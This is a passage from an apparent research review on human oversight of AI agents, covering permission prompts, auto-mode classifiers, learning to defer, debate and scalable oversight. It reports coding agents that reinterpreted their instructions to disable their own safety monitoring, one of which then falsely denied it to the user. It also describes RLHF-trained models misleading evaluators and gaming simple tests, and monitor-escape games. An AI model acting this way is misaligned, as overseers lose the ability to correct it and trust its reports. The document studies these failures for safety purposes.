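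The user has only a veto, so, unlike Cohen and Hutter's mentor, she has to recognize a dangerous command when the agent proposes it.

### How oversight changes with experience

Claude Code users can turn off permission prompts for a whole session. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

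Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed, though it adds that they may also be attempting harder tasks. Watching works for mistakes that develop slowly, such as a redesign going in the wrong direction, but is little use against a command that deletes a database in a second.

The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked for approval of an action in only 11%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), so the agent had probably failed to ask about something it needed to know. Claude itself sorted the stops and interruptions into these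 categories. Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

### What a high approval rate can show

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Perhaps the agent rarely proposes anything objectionable, or perhaps users click without reading. Some invented numbers for 1,000 prompts show that both can produce the same rate:

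| | Bad prompts | Bad prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Bad prompts approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user, good agent | 30 | 27 | 3 | 3 |
| Inattentive user, poor agent | 100 | 20 | 10 | 80 |

Both users approve 970 of 1,000 prompts, so neither can have stopped more than 30 bad ones. But when dangerous commands are rare, even a perfect reviewer hardly changes the approval rate. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, catching every dangerous command instead of none lowers the rate by 0.1 percentage points. That difference is too small to detect among the prompts people refuse for other reasons, such as preferring another approach.

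Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval, so they read at least some requests critically. A plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does, so a higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that they skim the commands.

A better test is to plant a command that a careful reviewer should refuse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors to check whether overseers are still paying attention. Anthropic's August post describes such a study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

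The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Each of them saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing the prompts. Still, about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session, so tiredness can explain only part of the failure.

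If reviewers do tire, asking them less often can be safer. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer of 125 mostly difficult agent actions. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first 25 requests, then her catch rate falls 2 percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. When the system asked her about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it asked about 64% of all actions. Turan assumed this fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and a reviewer who starts at a 17% catch rate, as Anthropic's testers did, has much less accuracy to lose to fatigue.

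Some prompts give even an attentive reviewer too little information to catch a harmful action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

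### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had already bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at some point, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. Anthropic's replacement for the prompts, auto mode, became the default on three subscription plans in August 2026. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

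Auto mode handles an action in up to four steps:

1. Reading files and editing files inside the project go ahead without a check.
2. Other actions go to a classifier, a separate language model that judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations.
3. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it considers the case again, this time reasoning step by step.
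4. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over the decisions.

Anthropic's engineers tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The "overeager" actions are real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorized:

| | False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses on 52 overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
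|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions and ten overeager ones. The quick check alone would block about 850 of the harmless actions and miss 0.7 of the overeager ones on average. Adding the second check reduces the number of harmless actions blocked to 40 but increases the number of overeager actions missed to 1.7. The 17% miss rate with both checks is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

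Anthropic's engineers call auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip all the prompts and arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully. The study of 1,053 testers suggests that the second group is small. The classifier blocked 937 of the planted commands. Of the 116 that it allowed, the testers had refused only six. Having people like these testers review the commands that the classifier allowed would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

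Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

OpenAI built a similar stand-in for Codex, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. The agent works freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, and a second agent reviews any action that would reach outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Users therefore had to answer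 three questions instead of 720, but those three were cases in which neither agent had found an acceptable way forward.

### A model trained on a person's blocks

The idea of a stand-in for a human approver is older than coding agents. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn Atari games by trial and error without ever causing a catastrophe, which they defined separately for each game. In Space Invaders, the catastrophe was the agent shooting its own barriers. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, she replaced its action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty.

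The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate her decisions. They started with a very low threshold for blocking and raised it only as far as the agent needed to learn the game. The Blocker then took over permanently. It prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. But in Road Runner, where dying on the first level counted as a catastrophe and could happen in more varied ways, it cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

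The stand-in has to be permanent, because an agent that received penalties for catastrophes but was no longer blocked never completely stopped causing them. In Pong, this happened because the agent forgot how bad catastrophes were and had to relearn it.

Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much of a person's time the training takes:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

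In Pong, the person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 observations, and training the Blocker required 120 catastrophes, which took about four and a half hours in total. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations. Training the Blocker on such an agent would take 110 days. A safer agent makes the Blocker slower to train because the person spends nearly all her time watching harmless actions. Anthropic's engineers had a related problem. They had just 52 real overeager actions because they could collect one only when an agent attempted it and someone recorded it.

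### What the stand-in inherits

The first Blocker for Road Runner failed. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight, because the agent had reached a position on the screen unlike those in the training examples. The researchers then searched the 20,000 training frames for mistakes in the human's labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 2,000 to 100 per million frames. The overseers were two of the researchers, who knew exactly what counted as a catastrophe but still made mistakes that the Blocker learned.

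Claude Code's classifier follows written rules instead of copying users' clicks, so users' carelessness can't affect it in the same way. But human judgment still affects the test, because the 52 overeager actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The miss rate therefore leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. If employees overlook as much as Anthropic's testers did, the set may consist mainly of the actions that are easiest to notice.

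OpenAI measured how convenient Auto-review is by running it on requests to act outside the sandbox that users had approved. It approved 99.1% of them, which shows that it will rarely get in users' way. This is evidence that the reviewer's decisions are right only to the extent that the users' were, and a user who clicks through prompts would approve bad requests too.

A system that learns directly from approvals can make the effects of an overseer's lapse permanent. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding assistant that uses a developer's past decisions to adjust how often it asks for permission. In a test with an invented developer who approved 95% of requests, the system inferred that she preferred fewer questions and stopped asking her to approve low-risk plans, but it kept its checks on sensitive files. If a real developer had approved 95% because she was tired, the system would have mistaken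 her tiredness for a preference.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. They found that scrutiny depends on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task, and they advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. Writing rules in advance may not solve the problem either. In an experiment by Yan, which they cite, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and policies that the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approving actions one at a time.

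People also differ in what they consider risky, so a stand-in for a human reviewer has to adopt somebody's standard. Turan had a language model play three reviewers and label the same 125 actions. As the pragmatic reviewer, it labeled 87 safe, and as the cautious one, 45. Human reviewers may agree more or less than these simulated ones.

An automated approver can also lack the same information as the person it replaces. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code to deploy a project with a particular tool. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what she had requested, but the tool also overwrote her source code. The paper proposes running each command in a sandbox first and giving the approver a short report of what changed. With that report, the approver blocked the command, and the agent copied the files safely by itself.

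### Instructions taken as permission

In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly counted the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents made this kind of mistake, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). While doing routine engineering work, both agents weakened a system that monitors agents for misbehaviour. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) gives more detail.

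In the first case, a researcher told an agent not to post any messages in Slack, the company's chat system, while it searched there for feedback. The agent first decided that this instruction did not cover automatic safety alerts, then reversed its decision and suppressed them. In the second, a user asked an agent to copy part of a program from a reference version. The agent already had an instruction never to disable the monitor, but when it passed the work to a second agent, it told that agent to keep the monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference. Both agents then treated the looser wording as permission to remove the monitoring.

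A better test for unfamiliar situations would not have helped here, because OpenAI's agents had identified the right question and considered it. Uber's car in Tempe, by contrast, did not recognize an emergency until it was too late. The agents then answered the question themselves instead of asking the person who had given them the task, who could have settled it. In the designs of Cohen and Hutter and of Plaut and colleagues, a calculation triggers the query, so the agent cannot argue itself out of asking. A coding agent also has no equivalent of the distance check in Plaut and colleagues' learner, so it cannot measure how far an instruction about chat messages is from a decision about safety alerts.

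The second case also shows how an agent can seem to have permission that no person gave. The looser wording came from one agent, and the agent that received it had no other instructions to go by. Anthropic's engineers designed auto mode with this problem in mind. Its classifier checks a task when one agent hands it to another, because to the second agent every task looks as if the user had authorized it.

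When the user asked the agent directly whether it had removed the monitor, it falsely said it had not. She was attentive and asked the right question, but the answer gave her no reason to correct anything.

OpenAI suggests that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, with the agents too determined to finish the task, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet. It has since specifically instructed Auto-review to block attempts to disable this monitoring. That takes one decision away from the agents, but for most other actions they still judge for themselves whether an instruction covers what they are doing.

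## Overseers who know less than the AI

A tester who read the planted command in Anthropic's study could see that it was dangerous, but an overseer can read every word of a proposal and still misjudge it because the AI knows more than she does. In learning to defer, the system can simply stop consulting an expert like that.

### When the model is better at everything

If the model is more accurate than the expert on every input, the optimal deferral rule never hands over a case.

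Suppose cases range evenly in difficulty from x = 0 to x = 1. The expert is right with probability 0.90 − 0.20x and the model with probability 0.98 − dx, where d gets smaller as the model improves on hard cases. The two are equally accurate at x = 0.08 / (d − 0.20). The model decides the cases below that point and defers the harder ones to the expert.

| d | Model's accuracy alone | Curves cross at | Share of cases deferred | Points the expert adds |
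|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 78% | 0.40 | 60% | 3.6 |
| 0.35 | 80.5% | 0.53 | 47% | 1.6 |
| 0.30 | 83% | 0.80 | 20% | 0.2 |
| 0.28 | 84% | 1.00 | 0% | 0 |

The expert is 80% accurate in every row. Her usefulness falls much faster than her workload. At d = 0.30 the system still sends her one case in five, but doing so corrects only one error in 500 cases. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) note in *To Ask or Not to Ask* that most of the literature sets the penalty for consulting the expert to zero. With a penalty of 0.02 per case, the system would already stop deferring at d = 0.30.

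This is the right outcome for a classifier whose answers someone can check. It does not carry over to designs in which the agent asks a mentor because a situation is new. However accurate the agent is elsewhere, it has no success rate of its own in that situation to compare with the mentor's.

### What the human still has

One reason to keep the human is her authority. When a customer decides whether to change her flight, her wishes determine the right answer, so she is not predicting it. The robot in the off-switch game consults the human only while it is unsure of her wishes, but a designer may think that she should have the last word even when the robot is sure. The law may also require a human decision.

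The other reason is that she may have information the model lacks. Pugnana and colleagues show that deferral can waste this information. In their example, each patient belongs to one of four groups, which depend on two yes-or-no facts. The model gets the first fact from the patient's vital signs, and only the doctor learns the second, by talking to the patient. Each has to guess the missing fact, so each is right half the time, and so is any system that picks one of them to answer. A model that also receives the doctor's fact is always right.

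If the second fact is instead "yes" for 75% of patients, the model can guess "yes" and be right 75% of the time, while the doctor is still right only 50% of the time. The optimal rule never defers to her, although asking for her fact would raise accuracy from 75% to 100%.

Pugnana and colleagues therefore train two models, one that works alone and one that also receives the expert's input. The system asks the expert when her input is expected to reduce the error by more than a threshold, which depends on how many questions the designers allow. They tested this on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each read by at least three physicians for four conditions. When the expert's input was a single verdict of healthy or not, the method did no better than deferral. When it was the share of physicians who had reported each condition, accuracy was up to about 5% higher, with the expert consulted on 90% of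 images. Some of that gain may come from pooling several physicians' readings rather than from getting more detailed answers.

A model that knows more than its human overseer can still benefit from asking her for information, but this leaves the decision with the model. For example, a travel robot that asks about a customer's calendar and then books whatever it prefers has used her knowledge without deferring to her.

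### When the human has the last word

Designers who want to preserve the human's authority usually show her the AI's suggestion and let her decide. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, and more than 95% of the systems worked this way. It measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

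| Comparison | Effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Human with AI, against the human alone | +0.64 |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the last two rows. When sorting bird photographs, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI alone was 73% accurate, and people using the AI were 90% accurate. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI alone was 73% accurate, and people using the AI were 69% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are poor at it overrule the AI at the wrong times.

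Giving humans the final say on hotel reviews lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points compared with the AI alone. The AIs in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and today's systems probably outperform people on more of the same tasks. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

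Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. They reexamined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found only ten in which participants were told whether their answers were right. The typical study was a single session of 30 trials without practice. When participants saw the AI's explanations but weren't told whether their answers were right, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When participants got both explanations and feedback, the human and AI together tended to do better (g = +0.30), though the margin of error included zero. No study varied the feedback while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

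Such feedback also requires someone to establish the right answer, which is easy for bird photographs but much harder for a research plan that only the AI fully understands.

### Training a model on the judge's approval

Human judges' errors matter more when a model learns from their judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to imitate those ratings, and the original model learns to get high scores from the reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training improves a model's answers or only makes them more convincing in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

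They trained small language models, by today's standards, on two tasks. One was answering questions about long stories, and the other was writing programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. The models' accuracy barely changed, but people approved more of their work and made more mistakes in judging it:

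| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, with a reward model for general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Stories, with a reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

On stories, the trained models invented evidence or quoted selectively. On programs, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. It learned to write programs that passed such tests but were still wrong.

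The result for stories is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story. The trained model therefore could not learn to answer correctly and could increase its reward only by sounding right. When they gave both models the whole story and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign of the model gaming its reward.

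Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. They accept that training on approval gives a model a reason to mislead. Their corrected run also differs from the case that worries safety researchers, in which the model can find the right answer but the judge can't check it. The answering model and the judge model both saw too little of the story in the original experiment and enough of it in the corrected one.

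### Chains of overseers

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI. They had language models play four games in which an overseer, the Guard, tries to stop an opponent, Houdini. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the Guard audits a program in which Houdini may have hidden a flaw. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping its company.

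They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. Two players with equal scores each win half the time, and a player 400 points ahead wins ten games in eleven. They also took each model's general Elo score from a public ranking and estimated how much each gain in general ability adds to its skill as a Guard or as Houdini.

A weak overseer need not face the strongest system directly. She can check a slightly stronger model, which then checks a stronger one, and so on up the chain. Every check has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the game favours the Guard by 400 points when both sides are equally able, and the system at the top is 800 points stronger than the first Guard:

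| Checks in the chain | Chance that one check succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four checks work best here, but the chain still fails two times in three. When the top system was 400 points stronger, Engels and colleagues estimated that the best chain would succeed in 13.5% of cases in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. It would succeed in 51.7% of debates, where a judge tossing a coin would succeed in 50%. The chain's success rate in all four games falls as the gap grows.

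Some results are more encouraging. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, extra ability helped the Guard more than it helped Houdini. It helped Houdini more in Backdoor Code, where stronger models were more likely to write a flaw that worked but no better at hiding it. The models were instructed to play these roles, and Engels and colleagues caution that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping.

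### Help from debaters and critics

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to help a judge who knows less than the AI. Two equally able AIs argue for opposite answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people in five experiments, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether the United States once restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

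Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for a right or wrong answer assigned to it, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started ten points lower, which exaggerates the contrast. It finished about nine points ahead, a gap that could be chance with roughly a hundred people in each experiment.

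Pooling votes from several judges, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Across two of the experiments, judges were right 61.3% of the time after reading the debate, and 75% of the time when they were at least 85% confident. They were that confident in only 27.6% of verdicts, so a system that relied on those verdicts would need another way to settle the rest.

Language models were less consistent as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. When three copies of the same model discussed a case, a lone dissenter abandoned a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone dissenters abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones.

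A simpler form of help is a critic that checks one proposed answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. In three of five model pairings, adding a critic raised the judge's score, which counts right and wrong answers equally, by 7 to 16 points over hearing only from the model that proposed the answer. Most of the gain came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing.

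In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge often repeated its claims without checking them. One judge checked the work in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and that programs and puzzles are unusually easy to check.

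People have also done well with AI help on checkable tasks like these. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed debt cases that courts may decide without hearing from the debtor. They checked seven requirements, such as the date of the last payment and the debtor's address. Reviewers with an AI assistant found at least as many defects as unaided reviewers on six of the seven. They sometimes relied on it too much but caught most of its mistakes.

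### Knowing a safe action and spotting a dangerous one

All of these judges had to decide whether somebody else's answer was right. A mentor in the safety designs only has to know one safe action. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that this is less demanding than the job of the person who blocked actions in Saunders and colleagues' Atari experiments.

The difference grows as the AI's plans get longer. Suppose an agent that runs a chemical plant proposes a plan in which no single step is dangerous, but two of the steps may be dangerous together, such as closing a drain and later heating a tank. A supervisor who checks every pair of steps, at one minute each, needs:

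| Steps in the plan | Pairs to check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45 minutes |
| 100 | 4,950 | 83 hours |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | About four working years |

The mentor's task doesn't grow with the length of the agent's plan. If the agent hands over control before starting the plan, she can keep the plant running as usual or begin a normal shutdown without understanding what the plan was.

Designers can lose this advantage by how they present a query. If the agent shows the mentor a finished plan with a button to approve it, she has to judge the plan after all. Coding agents and the off-switch game both work this way. Nayebi's guarantee requires the overseer to be vigilant, but this vigilance depends only on what the overseer knows, so an overseer who doesn't understand a plan can be vigilant and still let a harmful plan go ahead.

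The mentor may also stop knowing any safe action, though probably later. Suppose the agent spends several years redesigning the plant until it runs at pressures no operator has worked with. Leaving the valves alone may then be dangerous, and the old shutdown procedure may no longer work. Cohen and Hutter's agent and Golden Handcuffs make this less likely because they avoid unprecedented events, so the plant stays closer to what the mentor knows. Relaxing that caution to get a more capable agent makes it more likely that the mentor will be left with a plant she can't run.

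### Whether assisted overseers can keep up

The optimistic view is that an overseer can be less able than the AI, because checking an answer is easier than finding one. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, models that solved 60–74% of problems correctly judged 76–91% of proposed solutions. If a critic can also point to the line where a program fails, the overseer only has to check that line. The people who reviewed debt cases had this kind of help, since they could look up a date or an address in the documents. If stronger AIs make better critics, this help improves along with the systems people oversee.

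There is also some evidence that debate can improve the AI itself. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues in which training through debate reduced reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task properly) compared with standard training on feedback from an AI. Carro and colleagues also cite work by Wells and colleagues in which debaters trained with a weaker judge became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

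The pessimistic view is that the human's decision gradually stops mattering. In the three pairings where a critic helped, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's. The judge had in effect adopted the critic's verdicts, so its reliability depended on the critic's. If a human relies on a critic in the same way, someone has to make sure the critic is honest. Engels and colleagues note that two advanced debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge.

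An overseer who is barely better than chance also has little effect on whether a risky system is worth using. Suppose one proposal in 100 is harmful, each of the others brings a benefit of 1, and the overseer is equally accurate on good and bad proposals:

| Overseer's accuracy | Asking her beats acting without her if the harm exceeds | Using the AI at all stops being worthwhile if the harm exceeds |
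|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 1,881 |
| 65% | 53 | 184 |
| 58% | 72 | 137 |
| 50% | 99 | 99 |

A 95% accurate overseer justifies using the AI over a wide range of risks. A 58% accurate overseer, about as accurate as the individual judges after a debate, is worth consulting only when the harm is between 72 and 137 times the benefit. If the harm is smaller, she blocks too many good proposals, and if it is larger, nobody should use the AI even with her approval. When the harm is a million times the benefit, even the 95% accurate overseer is not enough to justify using the AI.

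These accuracies come from short experiments in which people read a few hundred words on a subject they didn't know. A trained overseer with more time and access to the evidence should do better, as the reviewers of debt cases did. But Claude Opus 4.5 is no longer among the strongest models, so the gap between the debaters and a human judge has probably widened.

The two views disagree most about tasks where nobody can break the answer into parts that a person can check. A person can check a date on a court form, for example, but an AI's claim that a new chemical process will stay stable for ten years may have no checkable parts. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper about deploying AI agents in companies, warns that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking. Instead of certifying the AI alone, it proposes measuring how reliable a particular AI and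 its human overseers are together, and how much work the oversight takes.

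## Which repairs carry over to the safety designs

Learning to defer offers remedies for an expert who is wrong, who changes or who is away. The table pairs these remedies with safety designs that rely on a human as the safeguard. The pairing is an inference, because researchers have tried hardly any of the remedies on the designs they are paired with.

| Design | What it assumes of the human | What breaks first | Nearest remedy in learning to defer |
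|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | Never causes the catastrophe and answers at once, but may change over time and need not judge plans | One slip can end the protection against that event | Estimate the mentor's error rate |
| Golden Handcuffs agent (Ebtekar and Cohen) | The same, of every mentor | A slip by any one mentor uses up some or all of the protection | Send each case to the most reliable mentor |
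| Learner that asks for help (Plaut and colleagues) | Almost always safe, never changes, answers at once | A slip becomes a precedent for similar inputs | Let the estimate of the mentor vary with time (Mou and colleagues) |
| Delegative learner (Kosoy) | Never steps into a trap, even if she is rarely right | The agent repeats a rare slip | Estimate how often she is right in each kind of situation |
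| Off-switch robot (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | Errs less often than a limit that falls as the robot grows more confident | A run of mistakes ends her veto | Keep asking now and then, to detect her recovery |
| Obedient robot (Nayebi) | Is present and stops every plan she can tell is harmful | She lets through a plan she does not understand | Ask for her information as well as her verdict (Pugnana and colleagues) |
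| Robotaxi with remote staff (Waymo) | Answers promptly | All the cars ask at once | Defer less when the queue is long (Saketos and colleagues) |
| Test car with a backup driver (Uber) | Watches without a prompt | Her attention lapses | None, because the remedies all start from a request |
| Coding agent that asks permission | Reads and understands each command | She approves without reading | Count her workload and ask less (Zhang and colleagues) |

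### What the remedies require

Nearly every remedy in the last column depends on finding out, at least occasionally, whether the human was right. Dang and colleagues argue that deferring to experts makes no sense without a consistent source of truth to rate them against. In Plaut and colleagues' models, the agent never observes a payoff. And 99 times out of 100, a mentor who takes a 1% risk looks the same as one who takes none.

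*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns to correct an expert's predictable errors. If a weather model follows the daily changes in temperature but always forecasts two degrees too high, a rule that has to use its forecasts unchanged may stop consulting it, whereas this system can subtract the two degrees and keep consulting it. The system learns the correction from the true outcome, which it sees in every round, and the proof assumes that consulting the expert does not affect that outcome.

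Neither condition holds in a chemical plant. The mentor answers there by acting, which changes what happens next, and no instrument measures the size of the danger she avoided. A learned correction would also replace her action with the agent's version of it, so the agent could do something she would never do.

Near misses might fill part of the gap. Plaut and colleagues allow that a system can perhaps detect them in some cases. If a plant has 100 near misses for every toxic release, designers can show that fewer than one decision in 10,000 is followed by a release by showing that fewer than one in 100 is followed by a near miss. That takes about 300 checked decisions. But nobody can have measured the ratio for an event that has never happened.

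Learning to defer also minimizes average loss. Over a million cases, Dang and colleagues' bound allows about 10,000 more errors than the best fixed rule, if we leave out constants. That is a good result for sorting news articles, but if one error in 10,000 were irreparable, it would allow one catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues' bound on total regret is stricter, but it requires a perfectly consistent mentor.

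The conflict is greatest when the human looks unreliable. A learning-to-defer system then keeps more cases for itself, as Mou and colleagues warn, but a safety design most needs the human when its own model may be wrong. Ebtekar and Cohen make the same distinction, writing that learning to defer compares the success rates of the AI and the human, while their agent reacts to situations for which it has no learned model.

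### Proving that a mentor is safe enough

Comparing two decision-makers takes little evidence. About 30 verified answers were enough to tell a radiologist who is 70% accurate from one who is 88% accurate. Showing that a mentor almost never makes a dangerous error is much harder.

To be 95% confident that a mentor errs in fewer than one in 10,000 answers, designers need to check about 30,000 answers and find no errors. A mentor who errs in exactly one in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of getting through that many without an error (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the designers find one error, they need about 47,000 answers in total. At 100 answers per working day, 30,000 take more than a year, and the mentor may change in that time.

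The test also rejects many good mentors. A mentor who errs once in 100,000 answers, ten times better than the standard, still has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 30,000.

The mentor's answers also need a grader who is more reliable than the mentor. A grader who is wrong once in 1,000 times would mark about 30 of a flawless mentor's 30,000 answers as errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, required at least 90% label accuracy in the datasets they used to compare human and AI oversight. That is reasonable for comparing judges who are right about 60% of the time, but if 10% of the labels were wrong, a flawless mentor would appear to make 3,000 errors.

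The checked answers must also come from the kind of situation in which the agent will ask. If only one checked case in 100 is unfamiliar in the relevant way, the designers need to check three million cases to collect 30,000 unfamiliar ones. In most applications, then, they will know a mentor's error rate only roughly, and a useful repair has to work with that rough estimate.

### Mentors who must agree

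Adding a second mentor seems to make a very low error rate easier to establish. Checking about 300 answers is enough to show that one person errs less than once in 100 answers. If two such people must agree before anything happens, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together less than once in 10,000 times.

Independence carries the whole argument. If two people each err 1% of the time and the correlation between their errors is φ, the chance that both err is

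0.01² + φ × 0.01 × 0.99

At φ = 0.1 this is about one in 920, and at φ = 0.4 about one in 250. Directly confirming the one-in-10,000 figure would again take 30,000 cases, each answered by both.

Most measurements of shared errors come from panels of language models that judge other models' work:

- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average error correlation of 0.39 and carried as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set.
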